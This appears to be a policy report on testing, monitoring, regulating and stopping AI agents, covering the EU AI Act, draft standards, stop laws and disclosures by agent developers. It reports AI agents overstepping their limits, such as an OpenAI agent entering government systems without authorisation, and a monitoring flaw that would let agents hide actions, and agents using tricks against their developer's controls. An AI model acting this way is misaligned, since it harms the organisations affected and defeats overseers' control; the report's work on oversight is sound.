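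Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* says that the model was also better at completing complex tasks and less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a job is done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it was difficult to keep an agent within its limits while still letting it push through obstacles. Suppose the payment agent finds that a supplier's file needs a password it doesn't have. A lazy agent skips the invoice, a good one asks for access, and an overreaching one searches for somebody else's password. Testers who counted only completed jobs might prefer the third, so they need to measure both how useful an agent is and whether it stays within its limits.

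The decision is a good example of a test changing what a company does, but it is harder to tell how strict the test was. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", and the published remarks don't include a failure rate or the threshold for passing. An outsider therefore can't use them to check whether OpenAI applies the same standard to the next model.

OpenAI has since released two related models. GPT-6.1 Terra came out in October, and OpenAI's example of its use is reading invoices and entering the details into accounting software. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that Terra is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and be honest about its limitations, but gives no figures for either. A firm can't tell from a relative improvement whether the model breaks its limits in one job out of ten or one out of 10,000.

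GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI set out to establish stronger safeguards after scrapping the earlier version, and that it calls the new one its most capable model for complex professional projects. The article describes gains in efficiency and in following directions for documents and spreadsheets, but doesn't give results on the scope tests that had held back GPT-6.1. Those results would matter more than the gains to a firm deciding how much authority to give the agent.

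### Watching after release

Continuous monitoring covers real jobs and real people, including ones the testers did not anticipate, and it provides a large sample. The payment agent makes 3,000 payments in three months, enough to bound its error rate at 0.1% if the firm's checks would catch every mistake and they find none. If the checks catch only 60% of wrong payments, finding none gives a bound of about 0.17%. The firm can estimate the share its checks catch by testing them with planted errors.

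Monitoring can also detect a change between tests, such as a rise in blocked attempts after a model update. It is less useful for preventing a rare disaster, because the first recorded failure may be the disaster itself. Monitoring also helps other people only if someone acts on what it finds. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching health spending logged in to an Australian government statistics service and gained access to three more government systems. According to UA.News, the authorities complained that OpenAI had taken almost three months to tell them. By late October, after a wider review of its agents' activity, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity.

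Outside evaluators can look for problems that a developer has missed or has reasons to play down. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities. According to The Straits Times, agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Such a flaw undermines every conclusion based on the monitoring, because an absence of alerts might mean either that the agents behaved well or that they hid what they did.

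Evaluators need enough access to find such flaws, and Bengio and colleagues call for secure access for independent third parties. They also warn that developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, even in safety evaluations, so people may struggle to verify the oversight. An outside evaluator could help by scoring a sample of runs by hand. Munirathinam did this with 30 transcripts and found an invalid category in the automated scoring.

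Evaluators should also retest systems after developers fix vulnerabilities. OpenAI told METR and Redwood that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but the two organizations had not verified the fixes when they published their findings in October.

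## What do current rules require, and what do deployed agents provide?

Whether a company must log what its agent does, or be able to stop it, depends largely on what the agent is for. The most detailed rules are in the EU AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689), which entered into force in August 2024 and also covers foreign companies that sell AI systems in the EU. The Act has no category called "agent", but Nannini and colleagues explain that an agent meets every part of its definition of an AI system. Lawmakers based that definition on what a system does, they write, so that the law would not have to be rewritten whenever designs changed.

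Meeting the definition brings few duties by itself because, as Gardhouse and colleagues point out, most of the Act's duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is a product covered by certain EU safety laws or helps keep one safe (Annex I), or if its provider intends it for one of eight areas, such as education or the justice system (Annex III). Nannini and colleagues sorted common agents by the rules their actions trigger.

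| What the agent does | Position under EU law |
|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk |
| Processes and pays invoices | Not high-risk for this work alone, though data protection law applies to personal details; high-risk if it also assesses people's creditworthiness |
| Answers customers and issues refunds | Has to disclose that it is AI; high-risk if it contributes to credit or insurance decisions |
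| Writes and deploys code | Disclosure duties, plus cybersecurity law if the code goes into products with digital elements |

The payment agent can empty the firm's account, but the strictest duties do not apply to it because Annex III is based mainly on risks to people's rights and safety, not on how much authority a company has given its software.

The firm could lose this advantage by also using the agent to rank job applicants. The agent would then become high-risk, and the firm would usually take over its provider's legal duties. According to Perez, the original provider would still owe the firm information and reasonable technical access, but under the Act that help is for certifying the system, not stopping it. The duty to act can therefore pass to a firm that is less able to act than the provider.

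### The duties in the AI Act

The Act's "provider" is roughly the developer that puts a system on the market under its own name.

| Article | Who must act | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system to log events automatically throughout its life | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 13 | Provider | Give deployers instructions that cover the system's abilities, limits and oversight measures | Same |
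| 14 | Provider | Build the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret its output, override it and stop it | Same |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign trained people with enough authority, keep the logs for at least six months, and suspend use if the system may present a risk | Same |
| 50 | Provider or deployer, depending on the duty | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and label certain AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 |

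The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply to providers and deployers from August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law to simplify the Act, postponed most of them. It came into force on 27 July, less than a week before the original deadline. At the end of 2026, no company has to comply with Articles 12, 13, 14 or 26 yet.

The date for the disclosure rules did not change, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) stresses. The one exception is for providers whose systems generate synthetic audio, images, video or text and were on the market before 2 August. They had until 2 December 2026 to mark that output, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). The European Commission has published guidelines on Article 50, and there is a voluntary code on marking AI-generated content, as Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*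 reports.

Article 50 is the part of the Act most likely to affect the payment agent. If the agent writes to a supplier's bookkeeper and answers her questions, its provider must design it so that she learns she is dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. The duty protects people, so it does not require an agent to identify itself to a website with a signed request. It also does not require anyone to tell the bookkeeper who authorised the agent or what it may do.

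### What counts as human oversight?

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a formal model of how the law might enforce oversight, reads Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system. The article does not require anyone to be present while the system runs. A regulator can verify a person's ability to override the system no better than a client can. An inspector can see that a company has named an overseer and installed an override button, but would need something like the planted-error test to find out whether the overseer notices mistakes.

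*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), a framework for enforcing policies on an agent's whole sequence of actions, argues that a company would meet the wording of Article 14 but miss its aim if a person had to approve everything the agent did. The experiments on approval fatigue support this. The framework would instead have software decide when to consult a person and record their decision, which works only if the software chooses the right cases.

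The stop requirement is also hard to check. Under Article 14, an overseer must be able to interrupt a high-risk system with a stop button or similar procedure so that it can "come to a halt in a safe state". Unlike the payment firm's 30-second rule, the article doesn't specify how quickly the halt must happen, how often it may fail or which record would prove a failure. Perez adds that the Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent, what counts as safe depends on which part somebody stopped and what they preserved.

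Suppose a company's recruitment agent starts rejecting nearly every applicant over 50, even though staff are following the provider's instructions. If the company has reason to think this endangers applicants' rights, Article 26 requires it to suspend the agent and inform the provider or distributor and the national authority. But someone has to notice the problem first, and Perez observes that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover risks that remain when it follows the instructions.

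A provider that takes corrective action must then inform the other affected companies. If it learns of a serious incident, it must report it within at most 15 days, or 10 if someone has died and 2 in certain wider emergencies. Those deadlines may suit an investigation, but they are far too long to contain an agent that acts every few seconds. None of these duties requires anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. A national authority can order a company to withdraw a dangerous system or disable its use, but has no power to stop the system directly.

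Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent whose behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. They advise providers to begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. An inventory would also be useful for the payment firm, even though the Act does not require one.

### The draft European standards

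European standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. The people who write the standards therefore have considerable influence over what the law means in practice.

The draft on oversight has changed shape. An earlier version of prEN 18229-1 covered logging, transparency and human oversight together, as a listing by ISS, Serbia's standards body, shows. The committee has since split up these subjects:

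- prEN 18229-1 now covers logging only. National standards bodies began reviewing it in May 2026, according to CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* page.
- prEN 18229-2 covers transparency, as listed in CEN/CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* entry.
- prEN 18229-3 covers human oversight. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, appeared on 7 August, and the public could comment until 7 October.

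An international logging standard, ISO/IEC 24970, is also in preparation. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) noted in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft but that neither logging standard was finished. ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025) is also a draft. The European committees had aimed to finish their most delayed standards by the end of 2026.

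The contents list published by DIN suggests that the oversight draft addresses several gaps in Article 14. The draft has clauses on how quickly people must react, overloaded overseers, tests for automation bias, and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. It distinguishes between continuous monitoring, responding to alerts and reviewing afterwards. Other clauses cover disregarding, overriding or reversing an output, and moving the system to a safe state. These topics match the evidence on human oversight fairly well, though the headings alone don't show how strict the clauses are.

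None of the headings mentions agents. Nannini and colleagues argue that any standard for Article 14 must address the gap in oversight when a system carries out many steps by itself. A chain of agents can widen that gap. In hiring, for example, one agent might rank the applicants, a second check their references, and a third, run by another company, book interviews. A recruiter who reviews the ranking could not tell that the second agent had confused two people with the same name. If she reverses a rejection, the third agent may already have given the interview slot to someone else. Most experiments on oversight, including those with coding agents, involve one person and one agent, so it is unclear how far their results apply to chains.

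The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, made a similar criticism of the earlier drafts. Its report, which predates the new oversight draft, concluded that the standards in preparation "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". The clause on situations in which people can't intervene in time may be the most useful for agents, if it requires providers to limit what the system can do instead of merely recording the problem.

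### Seven binding stop requirements out of forty instruments

Perez, whose study of recorded incidents found that most of the harmful AI systems were not stopped, also examined 40 sets of rules, including laws, international principles, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible.

| Instrument | What brings about a stop | Who can order it or must carry it out |
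|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | An overseer intervenes, a deployer sees a risk, or an authority finds a breach or a danger | The overseer and deployer halt the running system; authorities can remove it from the market |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | The head of any central government agency can require an emergency shutdown |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | An investigation finds a breach of safety or oversight duties | The science minister can order the company to end the breach |
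| Vietnam's Law on AI | A serious incident | Developers and providers must act; state agencies can also order a suspension |
| China's 2023 measures on generative AI | Illegal content, or a provider that refuses to correct it | The provider stops the content; regulators can suspend the service |
| China's 2026 measures on human-like AI | A major security threat, or refusal to make corrections | The provider limits or stops the service; regulators can order it stopped |
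| California's AI Transparency Act | A licensee alters a system so that it can no longer label its output | The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours; public lawyers can sue |

Only the EU AI Act, Korea's older law and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a system in operation. Californian companies that lose their licence must stop using the altered system, but the system can keep running wherever else the provider has licensed it. Perez considers Vietnam's allocation of responsibilities the most complete of any country's because it defines roles for both companies and the state after a serious incident.

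Korea's emergency shutdown power is probably weaker than it sounds. Any central government agency can demand a shutdown, but the law doesn't say which should act first, and a company can refuse if it has "good cause". Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to monitor and respond to accidents and to keep high-impact systems under human oversight. Under this law, an order to end a breach comes only after an investigation, so it would be of little use against an agent that was already emptying accounts.

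Perez found no law that provides for stopping an agent at several sites at once. No instrument in force covers the servers that run the agent, the processors or the power supply, and none of the seven instruments specifies who should coordinate a stop or when the system may run again. China's 2026 measures partly address the preservation of evidence by requiring a provider that stops a service over a security threat to store the relevant records.

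The figure of seven out of 40 slightly understates existing law. Perez counts 13 similar American statutes on companion chatbots separately. Counting them as one gives seven binding instruments out of 28, or 25% instead of 17.5%. About a dozen of the others are voluntary principles, standards or company policies that cannot bind anyone. He also leaves out laws on existing activities, such as road traffic codes that let officials suspend self-driving cars. His finding about the content of the seven is stronger, because more rules that were equally incomplete would not help an operator stop a distributed agent.

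### State laws and a proposed kill switch

The United States has no federal law on stopping a running AI system. State laws mostly require companies to report, assess or disclose. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, apply to developers of the most capable models. Developers must report certain critical safety incidents, including when a model deceives the developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

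The deception rule does not cover deception in an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exception is sensible because developers should be free to look for deception, but it may be hard to apply. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and lawyers could argue over whether that test was designed to elicit the tricks the agents used against OpenAI's own controls. Perez notes that even in a clear case, neither statute specifies what the office that receives the report should do or authorizes it to interrupt the model.

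The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would go further by requiring large developers to be able to stop a model from answering, cut off access, suspend a particular pattern of use and shut the system down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order these measures after a defined incident, and developers would have to preserve the model and its operating data. The bill does not specify the sequence in which the measures should be used, and it does not cover the servers or hardware on which agents run.

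California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Without such a provision, an official could order a shutdown that caused more harm than the agent would have.

### The Fable and Mythos order

In June 2026 the US government took two AI models offline for every user, without a law written for that purpose. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Fable was the same model as Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use, but it had filters that diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez cites an Axios report that the company had 90 minutes to take Fable down.

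The government ordered the June stop under export controls, which regulate foreigners' access to sensitive technology. It never published the order or stated its legal basis. An executive order signed a week earlier had addressed the risks of advanced models but gave nobody the power to halt one, and it expressly declined to authorise compulsory licensing. The executive order divided AI security tasks among several senior officials without naming a lead, and none of them was involved in the stop.

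The order produced quick results, which is the best argument for such a power. If a working method of bypassing safeguards could help attackers within hours, a public hearing might come too late, and publishing the evidence might spread the method. But Anthropic disputed the danger and said other public models had comparable abilities. Without a published finding, outsiders could not judge who was right.

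Export control was also poorly suited to the stated danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the bypass while a foreign hospital lost access. Unlike most laws, however, the stop included a staged return, which ended on 1 July.

That same month the government asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. The company complied under protest, although the agreements behind the request were voluntary. The two episodes show that American officials can influence a release without a dedicated law. Neither settles who could lawfully order a company to stop a dangerous agent already running, or how the company could challenge a mistaken order.

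### Guidance for agents

Guidance can be more specific to agents than laws are, partly because officials can publish it faster. In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority issued a governance framework for AI agents. It advises companies to assess and limit an agent's risks before deployment, make people meaningfully accountable, add technical controls and help end users act responsibly. This advice overlaps with the ten principles of the Singapore Consensus. Singapore had no binding AI statute as of July 2026, so companies could ignore the advice without breaking an AI law.

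In the United States, the general risk framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023 states that organisations should have mechanisms to override or deactivate an AI system. NIST started its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, published practices for finance that October. The Board's recommendations are not legally binding, but a bank may have to take them seriously if its supervisor adopts them. The payment firm could therefore face stricter conditions from its bank than under the AI Act.

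On 29 September 2026, the US president and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits the companies to having internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee. Perez points out that the accord does not mention halting an AI system.

The safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mainly concern whether to continue developing or release a model. None commits the company to making a deployed system interruptible. Microsoft's 2022 standard comes closer by requiring developers to describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user. Anthropic's voluntary promise to delay development when necessary also depends on its rivals, because it applies in only two of the three competitive situations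 its policy describes.

### What 30 agents provided in 2025

The counts below come from the AI Agent Index, in which Staufer and colleagues recorded what developers disclosed about 30 products. They used public documents, websites and demonstrations, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025, and did not test how the agents behaved.

| Feature | What the Index found among 30 agents |
|---|---|
| Stop controls | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 run autonomously with no documented way |
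| Traces | 10 show detailed actions and visible reasoning; 6 show a summary of the reasoning without detailed tool records |
| Disclosure of AI use | 21 have no documented practice of disclosing it by default |
| Sandboxing | 9 document an isolated environment |
| Agent-specific safety reports | 4 have one |
| Third-party safety tests | 3 document them; for 23, no information was available |

A feature may exist even if the Index found no public information about it. For example, a company may give its stop procedure only to paying customers. The Index marks these cases "none found" and uses "none" only where its researchers confirmed that a feature did not exist. The researchers asked every company for corrections, but only four gave substantive comments. Companies that publish a lot may also have been more willing to reply, which would make the gap between them and the others look larger.

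The presence of a control is weak evidence of its quality. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment, which a company with many agents might hesitate to do over one misbehaving agent. Two of the five browser agents gave users no easy way to intervene before the agent finished. The count of 20 also doesn't measure how quickly a stop took effect or whether it reached sub-agents.

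Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 entries on safety, evaluation and social impact. Information was missing most often for platforms that companies use to build agents for their own business (66% of entries, compared with 44% for chat products). Developers published no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents. Nine developers published capability benchmark results, but often without safety results for the same products. A buyer could therefore learn how often an agent completed a task, but not how often it exceeded its permissions.

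OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's browser agent, Comet, show how widely agents vary in control and transparency. ChatGPT Agent asked for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout, had its own safety report and was the only product that signed its web requests. Once a user started Comet, it proceeded without asking for such approval, and the researchers found no safety evaluation specific to it. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity argued that an assistant fetching a page for a user works like a human assistant and can therefore ignore a site's instructions to automated visitors.

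Companies that build business platforms often leave disclosure to their customers. That may have become riskier in the EU since August 2026, when Article 50 began requiring providers to design their systems so that people are informed. However, a customer that builds its own agent on a platform might count as the provider, and the duty would then fall on that customer. The 21 products without a documented practice were not breaking this rule in 2025, because it did not yet apply.

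Some of the best-known products have changed since the cutoff. The Index recorded that coding agents asked for explicit confirmation before sensitive actions, but Anthropic has since replaced most permission requests in Claude Code with an automated check by default. The company also published how many dangerous actions the check missed. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra includes measurements of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour. Users now have more evidence about how well these safeguards work, but Claude Code users have fewer chances to approve an action. Both companies were already among the developers that disclosed the most, so these changes are weak evidence about other products.

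### Mandatory rules or voluntary standards?

Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient, and their counts support that view, at least for public information. A company that publishes its agent's failures may lose customers to a rival that publishes nothing. A law requiring both to report would remove this disadvantage. A law can also protect people who have no contract with the deployer. The payment firm can refuse to buy an agent that keeps no logs, but its suppliers have no say in the purchase.

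Mandatory rules carry fixed costs, which weigh more on small companies. If compliance costs €50,000 a year, that is 2.5% of revenue for a firm that earns €2 million and 0.0025% for one that earns €2 billion. The standards themselves are a minor part of the cost. The German edition of the draft on human oversight costs from €105.20, and Nannini and colleagues list 11 relevant draft or supporting standards, so a full set at that price would cost about €1,160. Paying people who can interpret them alongside the eight other areas of EU law that Nannini and colleagues consider costs more.

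But small firms also benefit when the law puts duties on providers. The payment firm can't persuade a large software company to redesign its logs or add a way to stop each agent separately. If every provider must build these features, the firm pays only a share of the cost, and it can buy a suitable agent without hiring an engineer to inspect it. Cost is therefore a better argument for giving small deployers short, clear duties than for exempting the companies that supply them. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended AI Act gives particular attention to small and mid-sized companies.

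Early rules can also lock in the wrong method. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the AI Act assumes systems with clear boundaries, stable risks and well-defined human roles, because lawmakers wrote it before agents were common. Standards can become outdated too. According to Nannini and colleagues, the main classifications of attacks on agents came out after the drafting cycle for the European cybersecurity standard, and the January 2026 working documents did not yet reflect them. A provider that followed the finished standard might comply with the law and still be open to a well-known attack.

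Voluntary standards are easier to revise, but Gardhouse and colleagues warn that companies' discretion and their influence over standards could weaken the limits on agents. They also doubt that governments have the expertise and money to enforce the existing rules. A new duty would mostly burden honest companies if nobody checked compliance.

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of lock-in by requiring a result without prescribing the method. A law could require a high-stakes agent to halt within a limit that its deployer has justified and tested, and to leave records that an investigator can use. Standards bodies could then describe current methods and revise those descriptions every year or two. Article 14 already leaves the method open, but it defines the result too vaguely to measure. Deciding which agents to cover is harder, because a list based on people's rights misses the payment agent,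 while one based on permissions would need updating whenever a deployer connected a new tool.
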